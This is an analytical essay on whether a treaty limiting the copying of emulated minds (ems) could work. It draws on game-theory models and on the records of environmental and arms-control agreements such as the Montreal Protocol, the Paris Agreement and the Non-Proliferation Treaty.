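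Harstad describes how the length of a treaty can also put pressure on countries to join. A country that has already invested in clean technology can cut emissions cheaply, so its partners demand larger cuts from it at the next negotiation. Countries therefore invest less when a negotiation is close, which is a drawback of short treaties. If one country stays away, the others may sign only a short treaty while they wait for it, and the absent country also suffers from their low investment. In some versions of the model, this is enough to sustain a treaty with many more than three members. But it works only if the remaining countries would really choose the short treaty, and they may not if the low investment hurts them too much.

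Side payments are useful when some countries gain less from an agreement than others. Harstad cites work showing that a large treaty between very unequal countries may depend on them, and other work showing that they can increase emissions. Among identical countries, side payments work only if the original members can commit to staying. In the pollution example, three members could persuade a fourth to join by paying it 0.5 each, and each of the three would then get 13.5 instead of 11.5. But any of the three could get 15.5 by leaving the enlarged treaty.

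Deposits in escrow, meaning money held by a third party, could provide that commitment. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and collaborators that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit large sums and forfeit them if they break the rules. Nobody would then have to collect a fine from a government that refuses to pay. The same method could secure a peace treaty. The deposit must be larger than what a country gains by cheating before it is caught, which is 40.5 per period in the pollution example, and members must trust whoever holds the money and decides when a breach has occurred. Deposits also don't constrain countries that never sign.

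Better monitoring makes cheating less attractive, and it need not catch every violation. If the other countries notice cheating with probability q in each period and then abandon the treaty for good, Harstad's condition for the pollution example becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). The threshold is 0.5 if detection is certain, 0.91 if q is one in ten, and 0.99 if q is one in a hundred. Governments with a discount factor of 0.95 would need to notice only about one violation in nineteen. This again assumes they would carry out the punishment.

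Countries can also agree to smaller commitments. If δ is only 0.25, Harstad's condition still allows cuts half as large as the ideal ones. This works for pollution, where cutting half as much still brings much of the benefit. It works less well for em copying if those who remain free to copy can fill the market.

### The Alanya fishery

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed shared resources themselves, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin had thought impossible without state control or private ownership. One of her cases was the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey. According to Assadi, the fishers agreed in the 1970s to limit the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with one another. Each licensed fisher drew a spot by lot and moved one place along every day. The fishers monitored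 and enforced the agreement themselves. Ostrom also described farmers in Switzerland and Japan who had avoided overusing common land for centuries without relying on the state.

The Alanya rules dealt with several of the problems above. Everyone took turns at the good and bad spots, so there was little to gain from bargaining over shares. Anyone who took another fisher's spot was likely to meet its rightful user, who had a strong reason to object. The fishers saw one another constantly, so a cheat could expect a quick response. Licences kept outsiders from benefiting from the members' restraint.

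Assadi writes that the system required no outside power, which somewhat overstates the fishers' independence. Barrett points out that national legislation had already given the fishers' cooperative jurisdiction over such matters, and that a government could at least step in where local schemes like this one operate. Alanya therefore shows that people can devise and police their own rules without officials, but it is weaker evidence about what they could do with no state behind them.

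Some of the conditions that helped at Alanya would also exist globally. Governments deal with one another indefinitely, and there are only about 200 of them, which is few enough for some problems in Barrett's model. Other conditions would be missing. No authority could refuse a country a licence to copy ems, so a country could stay outside the agreement and profit from it. Countries also differ too much in size and wealth for a simple rotation to settle who gets what. A government running extra ems in a data centre would be much harder to spot than a boat in the wrong place, and other countries would have no national law to support them if they tried to stop it.

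## What environmental treaties have achieved

Governments have tried for decades to solve shared environmental problems by treaty. *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) counts nearly 700 such agreements. Under many of them, each country is meant to give something up for a benefit that all countries share, as it would be under a worldwide limit on em copying.

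### Evidence from all kinds of treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest study of whether treaties work, and it covers more than environmental treaties. The researchers searched for every study that had measured a treaty's effects quantitatively. They found 224 among 24,096 records, and 82 of those gave enough detail to combine. The combined analysis covered 53 multilateral treaties.

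The original studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows, health and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). An effect of 2% with a standard error of 1% has a z of 2, while an effect of 20% with a standard error of 20% has a z of 1. The z-statistic therefore measures how strong the evidence for an effect is, but not how large the effect is.

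Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In the other five areas (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security), the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. Some treaties were associated with harm. After countries joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, child labour tended to increase. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, because they face few consequences for ignoring them.

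Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms worked better than those without. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier defined these mechanisms as provisions that let a court, committee or other legal authority impose a specific sanction. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Treaties negotiated among a few countries also seemed to do better than those among hundreds.

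The team's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed policy area and enforcement among the planned main comparisons, so the researchers did not simply search the data until they found a result. But the evidence is thin for such a sweeping conclusion. *Lessons for COP30 3 reasons why environmental treaties consistently fail* describes the study as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, which is roughly how many treaties exist. The study covered about one in 5,000 of them, and researchers probably chose to study those because they were important or had good data.

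Failing to find an effect is also different from showing there is none, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have studied many treaties too little to tell whether they work. The finding on enforcement is a correlation as well. Governments that already intend to comply may accept penalties more readily because they have less to fear from them.

Even the exception for trade is not fully settled. *Does the WTO promote trade?*, by Campos, Larch and colleagues, collects 2,547 estimates of how much the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its predecessor increased trade. The estimates vary widely, and some are negative.

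Studies that measured treaties' effects from the date of signing found the largest effects. Those that measured from ratification found much smaller effects, and those that measured from entry into force found none, as Hoffman explained in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. He concluded that treaties work mainly by changing norms during the negotiations. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed treaties when they were already changing their policies for other reasons.

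### Why compliance is a poor measure

Countries keep most of the treaties they sign. But Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that countries mostly sign treaties that require little of them. If so, their compliance is weak evidence of cooperation.

Downs and colleagues gave the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts and finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, in which case she can learn little from the count.

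Compliance doesn't show how much a treaty changed a country's behaviour, so Downs and colleagues proposed measuring a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. A country that was going to cut its pollution by 10% anyway can sign a treaty requiring an 8% cut and comply fully without doing anything differently. Another country that was going to increase its pollution by 20% might promise to hold it steady and end up 5% higher. It has broken the treaty, but its pollution is well below what it would have been.

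Deeper treaties also need stronger penalties, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. Downs and colleagues illustrated this with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% if they did not cooperate. A threat to suspend the deal for two periods can sustain a 5% cut in tariffs, but even a threat to abandon it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

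The history of trade agreements fits this argument fairly well. The WTO's predecessor authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation against violators close to automatic. Downs and colleagues conceded that some deep agreements have lasted without enforcement. They also conceded that their argument would fail if countries were seldom tempted to cheat, and that this is hard to establish because nobody can observe a government's preferences directly.

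A fair test of a treaty needs an estimate of what its members would have done without it. One method, called synthetic control, builds a stand-in for each member from a weighted average of countries that did not join. Researchers choose the weights so that the average tracks the member's emissions before the treaty, then compare the two afterwards. If a member's emissions fall from 98 to 90 while its stand-in's fall from 98 to 91, the estimated effect of the treaty is a reduction of 1, not 8.

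Benveniste and colleagues mostly relied on case histories. They asked whether governments made costly policy changes they would not otherwise have made, and whether reluctant governments changed position in the way each theory predicts. Both methods can go wrong, since a stand-in may differ from the real country in some unmeasured way, and historians may disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

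### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a successful environmental treaty. The best-known chemicals it covers are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the treaty in 1987 and every UN member later ratified it. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world by 2010. *Lessons for COP30* puts the reduction in all ozone-depleting substances at 98%.

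Downs and colleagues doubted that the treaty had caused much of this. They cited two economic studies from 1994, one by Scott Barrett, which concluded that countries had mostly promised cuts they were willing to make anyway. They added that most of the emissions cuts had come before ratification.

These studies considered only the treaty's early years, when it required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments strengthened it in 1990 and 1992 to require a complete phase-out. World production was close to its peak in 1987, so most of the eventual decline came after the treaty took effect in 1989. The claim that most cuts came before the treaty is therefore hard to accept for the phase-out as a whole, though the timing does not prove that the treaty caused the decline.

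Rich countries had good reasons to cut CFCs on their own. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the benefits at more than $1 trillion even if no other country acted, mainly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. Substitutes were also on the way. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and the big chemical firms could expect to sell the replacements.

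Poorer countries had less to gain and would have to pay for new equipment. China and India did not sign in 1987. Two parts of the treaty helped to change this:

- **Trade restrictions.** Members agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and later to stop importing some products that contained them. A country that stayed outside would lose suppliers and customers, and a factory that moved there to escape the rules could not sell its CFCs back to members.
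- **Payments.** In 1990 the richer members set up a fund to cover the extra costs of switching in developing countries, which also got about ten more years to complete the phase-out. China and India both joined within about two years.

It is hard to tell which of these mattered more, because both applied at once. Together they made nearly every government better off inside the treaty than outside it, so few had a reason to defect.

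Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their own production of CFCs, and the treaty has no factory inspectors. This became a problem with CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. The next year, researchers used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, but nobody has traced the rest.

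Chinese authorities stepped up inspections and prosecuted some producers, and the other members imposed no sanctions. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had returned to about their earlier level, and global emissions had fallen by more than they had risen. At its largest, the increase was about 4% of what the world had emitted in the late 1980s, so it delayed the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly. But detecting it took about five years and depended on the gas spreading through the air. Ems would leave no such trace, so other countries would have to look for signs such as heavy electricity use.

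In 2016 the members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the chemicals that had replaced CFCs. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, a conference paper, used synthetic control to study the amendment and found a sharp fall in HFC emissions among the countries that joined.

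### Kyoto and Paris

The same paper found no such effect for the two main climate treaties, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. After adjusting for the kinds of countries that took on commitments and for their past emissions, it could not distinguish either treaty's effect from zero. The method did detect an effect for Kigali, so an inability to detect treaty effects is unlikely to be the only explanation.

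Another possible explanation is that climate policies in member countries made solar panels and wind turbines cheaper, which would also have lowered emissions in the countries used for comparison. The method would then underestimate what the treaties achieved.

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. China, India and other developing countries had no targets. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Canada was far above its target and withdrew before it would have had to buy credits to make up the difference. The 36 countries that remained bound by targets all met them, though nine did so only by buying emissions credits from abroad.

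Russia shows how little this record of compliance means. Its target was to keep emissions at the 1990 level, but its economy had collapsed after 1990 and its emissions had already dropped by about a third, so it could comply without doing anything. Japan and Russia refused new targets for the following period, and the amendment that set targets for that period took effect only on its last day, 31 December 2020.

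Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target and must update it every five years. Nearly every country joined, because no country can be fined or forced to meet its target. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

Global greenhouse gas emissions reached a record of nearly 58 billion tonnes in 2024. In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, and 2.3–2.5°C if countries fully delivered their pledges. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections were 3–3.5°C. Some of this improvement may be due to the agreement, but clean energy also became much cheaper during the same decade. About 0.1°C of the latest improvement came from changes in method, and the agency expected the American withdrawal from the agreement to cancel out another 0.1°C.

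Benveniste and colleagues examined the role of ambitious but non-binding goals, such as the Paris goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. They grouped environmental agreements into 73 clusters of related treaties, eight of which contained such goals. The goals could have influenced policy in only two clusters, on acid rain in Europe and on the ozone layer. Even there, they mainly encouraged countries that already wanted to act and had little effect on reluctant governments.

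The conference paper attributes the difference between the Montreal Protocol and the climate treaties to how members can retaliate. The Montreal Protocol, like the WTO, lets members deny a benefit to the offender alone, which the paper calls "club reciprocity". The climate treaties rely on the threat that other members will stop cutting emissions too, which the paper calls "collective reciprocity" and which is the weak punishment in Barrett's model.

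The explanation fits the cases well, but the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol also had cheaper substitutes and fewer producers than fossil fuels do. Replacing fossil fuels affects almost the whole economy, and oil exporters stand to lose much of their income. With so few treaties to compare, it is hard to separate the effects of treaty design from those of cost. Governments could test the theory by attaching trade penalties to a climate treaty, but they have not yet done so. In November 2026 the annual UN climate conference ended without a pact after a dispute over fossil fuels.

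### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling starting with the 1985–86 season. Annual catches fell from above 60,000 in the early 1960s to roughly a thousand in recent years. Several whale populations, including many humpbacks, have recovered strongly.

Whale catches had already fallen by well over half before the vote to ban whaling, because whales had become scarce and vegetable oils and petroleum products had replaced whale oil. Most countries had therefore given up whaling and lost nothing from the ban. The ban's effect is clearest in the few countries that still wanted to hunt.

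The commission's rules let a member opt out of a decision by filing an objection. Norway did so, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to cut its access to American fishing grounds. Downs and colleagues cite the American laws that allowed such penalties as an example of enforcement by a single country. Japan kept killing whales under scientific research permits, then left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

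The ban probably reduced Japanese whaling for a time, but it did not bind the countries that most wanted to hunt. Earlier quotas had a worse problem, which was false reporting. Between the late 1940s and the 1970s, the Soviet Union killed nearly 180,000 more whales than it reported, and the scale of this became known only in the 1990s, when Russian scientists published the true figures.

### Recent negotiations

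The High Seas Treaty, adopted in 2023, took effect in January 2026. It lets its members create protected areas in the waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, which make up nearly two thirds of the ocean. If members cannot reach consensus, a three-quarters majority can decide, but an outvoted member may opt out in some circumstances. The treaty leaves fishing quotas and seabed mining to the bodies that already regulate them.

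The United States had signed but not ratified the treaty when it took effect. Members cannot create protected areas until their first conference, which the treaty requires within a year of that date. The treaty shows that many governments can agree on procedures, but it is too early to say whether they will give up valuable fishing.

Negotiations on a treaty to reduce plastic pollution have gone worse. Talks failed for a second time in August 2025, after 12 days without progress on the text. One major dispute was whether to limit plastic production or only manage the waste, and oil-producing countries opposed production limits. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* describes a comment in *Nature* by Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater. They see the collapse as part of a wider "institutional paralysis", in which environmental treaties produce many meetings and decisions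 but little change outside them.

Governments came close to a binding worldwide rule on shipping emissions. Ships produce 2–3% of global greenhouse gas emissions, according to a coalition of environmental groups quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Shipping climate deal under strain as IMO talks resume in London* (2026). In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates shipping, approved the Net-Zero Framework. It would tighten fuel standards over time, charge ships that emit above a threshold, and spend the money on cleaner ships and on vulnerable countries. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reports that the framework would cover ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which account for over 85% of shipping's emissions.

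Such a rule should be easier to enforce than most climate policies because ships have to call at ports, where officials can inspect them whatever flag they fly. A country's ships would therefore gain little if it stayed outside the agreement, which gave opponents a strong reason to block the rule before it took effect.

The formal vote was due in October 2025. The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet* recounts that President Trump threatened sanctions against countries that voted in favour. Members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Saudi Arabia and Russia also opposed the plan. A powerful country can use the threat of sanctions to block an agreement as well as to deter others from breaking one.

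The plan was still largely intact in September 2026 (Schuler 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). Five days of talks in November failed to settle the fuel targets or the charges. On 3 December, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler 2026) reported that governments were about to delay adoption again and reopen the fuel targets. The rules would take effect in 2029 instead of 2027. The committee still had to approve this outcome the next day.

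A coalition of 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on a workable global climate framework for shipping, partly because the alternative is a patchwork of regional and national rules. But some shipowners who invested heavily in ships powered by liquefied natural gas have sided with the framework's opponents, according to Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again*.

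### What rate of success this suggests

The table compares the cases. The gain from defecting is a rough judgement of how much a government could expect to benefit by ignoring the rule while others kept it.

| Case | Gain from defecting | Monitoring | Penalties | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (CFCs) | Small for rich countries; larger for poor ones until the payments began | Self-reporting, plus independent air sampling | Trade restrictions on outsiders; possible loss of funding | Near-complete phase-out |
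| Kigali Amendment (HFCs) | Moderate | As for Montreal | As for Montreal | Sharp fall among members, on early evidence |
| Kyoto Protocol | Large for many countries | Detailed national reports and expert review | Tougher future targets, which a country could escape by leaving | No measurable effect on emissions |
| Paris Agreement | Large for many countries | National reports and expert review | None | Near-universal membership; no measurable effect in the one study above |
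| Whaling moratorium | Small, except for a few countries | Catch reports; some observers | Threats by the United States | Far fewer whales killed, but active whaling countries opted out or left |
| High Seas Treaty | Potentially large for fishing countries | Still to be worked out | None of any strength | In force, with no protected areas yet |
| Plastics treaty | Large for oil and plastics producers | None yet | None yet | Talks collapsed in August 2025 |
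| Shipping framework | Small once in force, because ports can inspect ships | Fuel records and port inspections | Charges; detention in port | Not adopted |

Five of these agreements have been in force long enough to judge. Two of them clearly changed what countries did, a success rate of 40%, or 60% if whaling counts as a third success. If the three recent cases are counted as failures so far, the rate falls to between 25% and 38%.

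However, Montreal and Kigali belong to the same treaty system, as do Kyoto and Paris. Counting each system once leaves one clear success, one failure and one mixed case. A list of treaties also leaves out problems for which governments never reached a treaty, so it makes coordination look easier than it is.

Benveniste and colleagues found that non-binding goals may have influenced policy in two of the eight treaty clusters that had them (25%), which is under 3% of all 73 clusters. The 25% figure is the better estimate of how often such goals work, and the lower figure is the better estimate of how often they have made a difference to environmental policy as a whole. Both are upper limits, because the researchers counted every case in which the goals could have had an effect.

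The estimated success rate for a limit on em copying should come from agreements where defecting would be very profitable. Of the agreements in force long enough to judge, only the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement fit, and neither has had a measurable effect on emissions. Two cases are too few to show that the success rate is zero, and neither treaty threatened outsiders with trade restrictions. The Montreal Protocol suggests that such restrictions and payments can reduce the gain from defecting, but that gain was modest to begin with. It would be much larger in an economy that doubled every month.

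## What arms control treaties have achieved

Under an arms control treaty, governments give up something that could help them defeat a rival. This makes such treaties the closest historical parallel to a limit on copying ems, because a country that secretly arms can gain far more than one that secretly makes CFCs. Arms control should be easier than limiting ems in one respect, because a government saves money by going without weapons but loses income by going without ems.

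Even so, most of the world's arming takes place outside any agreed limit. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) put military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output. They asked why governments so seldom agree to arm less, since rivals would be better off with the same balance of power at a lower cost.

### When inspectors learn too much

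Coe and Vaynman argue that governments refuse arms inspections because inspectors learn too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation for why governments don't agree to arms control is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a government could prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect its territory.

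In their model, one country might arm and another watches it. In each period the first country can pay k to arm in secret, and it succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability τ. A treaty spares both sides the cost of arming and fighting. The total saving is S, and the watcher can offer up to this much as a reward for compliance. G is what a cheater gains by having the new weapons instead of being caught without them. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, the first country complies when

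[λ + τ(1 − λ)] S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward that a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain minus the cost of arming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 20, λ is 0.1, k is 1 and G is 60. The condition becomes 2 + 18τ ≥ 5, so the watcher must detect at least a sixth of attempts. If the weapons are more decisive and G is 100, it must detect at least 39% or so.

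Spies and satellites may be good enough for this. If they are not, the watcher needs inspectors, and what they see would also help it win a war. Suppose the watcher would rather attack than keep the treaty once its detection rate passes 30%. If G is 60, a treaty can then work at any detection rate between 17% and 30%. If G is 100, no treaty can work, because inspections thorough enough for the watcher would also reveal enough to make it prefer attacking.

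If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two countries in the model could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. A country with perfect information would see the other start to arm and could respond as it would have without a treaty, so it would lose nothing by signing. This result depends on arming being a pure cost, but ems would earn more than they cost to run. The net cost of arming, k, would therefore be negative and a treaty would save much less, so even perfect monitoring might not be enough to secure a deal.

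### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument with case studies of Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the rivalry between the great powers in the 1920s and 1930s, and the Cold War. Together these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, so American officials concluded that it had something to hide. According to the paper, Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspections mainly to protect himself. The United States was trying to get him overthrown, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have helped his enemies reach him. The United States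 invaded in 2003, and its investigators found that the weapons no longer existed.

Between the world wars, governments limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open yards, where spies and newspapers could count them, so the naval treaties included no inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Verifying a limit would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks of war material had run low, and ministers feared that France would discover how little Britain's promise of protection was worth.

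During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but a similar negotiation succeeded a few years later, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space. Satellites could still miss medium-range missiles on mobile launchers. The United States proposed inspecting for them "anytime, anywhere", but its own officials eventually decided that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two sides agreed only after American negotiators narrowed the inspections and devised a sensor for a factory exit. The sensor could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones.

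These cases fit the theory closely, but they don't show how often the trade-off prevents a treaty. The 40% figure measures the size of the arms races, not the share of failed negotiations that the theory explains. Officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can also use secrecy as an excuse. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, offers a simpler explanation, that hostile governments will not limit weapons they consider critical to their goals (NIPP 2026). The two explanations overlap, since weapons that matter more to a government mean a larger G and closer monitoring.

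The trade-off could be severe for ems. A data centre would hold the files of a country's best workers, and an inspector who stole one could copy it without limit. A treaty limiting copying would need something like the factory sensor, which counted missiles without revealing their design.

### Fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. It lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep their arsenals because they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five will pursue disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome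 amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless negotiations succeeded. In 1970 there were five, or six counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Today there are nine. South Africa would be a tenth, but it dismantled its six weapons before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

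This comparison overstates the treaty's effect. When the treaty took effect, the world already had four or five fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy had feared there would be by then. He was also trying to win support for a ban on nuclear tests, which gave him a reason to emphasise the danger.

The pace of proliferation is more informative. Six countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1970, or about one every four years. Only four have done so since (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), or one every 14 years. The first three were outside the treaty at the time. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea came close to doing so. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found signs that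 it had separated more plutonium than it had declared.

Countries that join a treaty against nuclear weapons may be less likely to build them simply because they never wanted them. Suppose 90 out of 100 countries have no interest in the bomb and sign, while the other ten stay out and five of them build one. Half the outsiders then have a bomb and no member does, even though the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour.

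CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* discusses 13 quantitative studies, summarized by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, that reached differing conclusions about the treaty's effect. In their own 2016 study, Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for countries' reasons for joining the treaty and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. CSIS doubts that any such correction can work, because countries with very different intentions join and researchers have no definitive way to tell them apart.

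### Alliances, cost and pressure

One rival explanation is that many countries that could build nuclear weapons don't need to because the United States protects them. This fits Germany, Japan and Australia. But Britain and France were allied with the United States and still built their own, so protection is not always enough.

Cost explains less about why most countries have no nuclear weapons. It probably stopped many poor countries, but Pakistan and North Korea built them while poor, and rich countries with advanced nuclear industries have refrained.

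Pressure from the great powers is the strongest rival to the NPT as an explanation for the limited spread of nuclear weapons. South Korea started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay. The United States threatened to reconsider the whole alliance, and South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975. Taiwan gave up its programme under similar pressure. The Soviet Union also wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, above all to West Germany. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

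The treaty may also have had an effect. It gave American officials a specific commitment to press South Korea to make, and the inspections that followed ratification made it harder for the country to restart its weapons programme unnoticed. Inspections can also reassure a country that its neighbours are not building a bomb. The treaty probably made restraint last longer in countries that allies or great powers had already persuaded to hold back. How much it achieved by itself is unknown.

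The NPT shows that nearly all countries can keep to a limit on a decisive weapon for more than half a century. But the United States and the Soviet Union, two of the governments that did most to enforce it, were exempt from the limit and went on competing with each other. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide rose from about 38,000 in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. A treaty on copying ems that followed the same model would let a few countries run ems and forbid the rest, and those few would be enough to bring about the low wages Hanson predicts.

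### The treaty's troubles in 2026

Members review the NPT every five years. The 2026 conference ended in May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. According to the United Nations, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, revised his draft four times. He dropped or softened many passages the nuclear powers might have disliked, including criticism of growing arsenals and a call for a successor to the last American–Russian treaty. Negotiations broke down over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

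The failure has no legal effect, because members' obligations do not depend on the reviews. A bigger risk is that countries will leave, which they can do with three months' notice. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran's parliament had a proposal to withdraw on its agenda by October, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. In November, Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте* quoted the foreign ministry as saying Iran had not decided to leave.

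The Iranian lawmakers who want to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) make much the same argument as Coe and Vaynman. In Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, they complain that accepting inspections became "a tool for identifying and targeting the country's power components". They have an obvious interest in saying so, and the United States accuses Iran of denying inspectors access and enriching uranium beyond any civilian need. But a government that believes inspections help attackers choose targets will be reluctant to admit inspectors, whether or not it is right.

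### Chemical and biological weapons

Two treaties ban whole classes of weapons for every member, including great powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate. Member states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and in July 2023 the inspectorate confirmed that they had destroyed all of it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspections.

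The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them for a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments suspected that the programme existed, but they learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, so for about two decades only one of the two superpowers complied with the treaty.

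Members later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors could expose its defensive research and companies' trade secrets without reliably catching violators. The trade-off between transparency and security is severe here because a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant and can make deadly germs in small amounts.

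Verification did not prevent cheating on chemical weapons either. Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. International investigators later held its government responsible for further attacks, including one with sarin that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Other attacks used chlorine, a common industrial chemical that inspectors could not have removed from the country. The United States struck Syrian targets twice, and in 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

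The chemical weapons convention has still been more successful than the biological one, since its members verifiably destroyed stockpiles that had taken decades to build. Inspections explain only part of this success. Most armies had come to see chemical weapons as clumsy and of little use against troops with protective equipment, so they lost little by giving them up. Em copies, by contrast, would be useful every day, and like germs they could multiply from a small hidden stock.

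### How long limits between rivals last

The table lists limits on major weapons that powerful rivals agreed and that have since ended.

| Treaty | In force | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (battleships) | 1923–1936 | 13 | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| ABM Treaty (missile defences) | 1972–2002 | 30 | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty (land-based medium-range missiles) | 1988–2019 | 31 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
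| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | 1994–2009 | 15 | Expired |
| SORT (deployed long-range warheads) | 2003–2011 | 8 | New START replaced it |
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | 2011–2026 | 15 | Expired without a successor |

The median treaty duration is 15 years. Limits on long-range nuclear weapons lasted longer than any single treaty, because governments usually negotiated a new treaty before or soon after the old one ended. *After New START* (2026) describes February 2026 as the first time since the early 1970s that the United States and Russia had no binding limits on these weapons.

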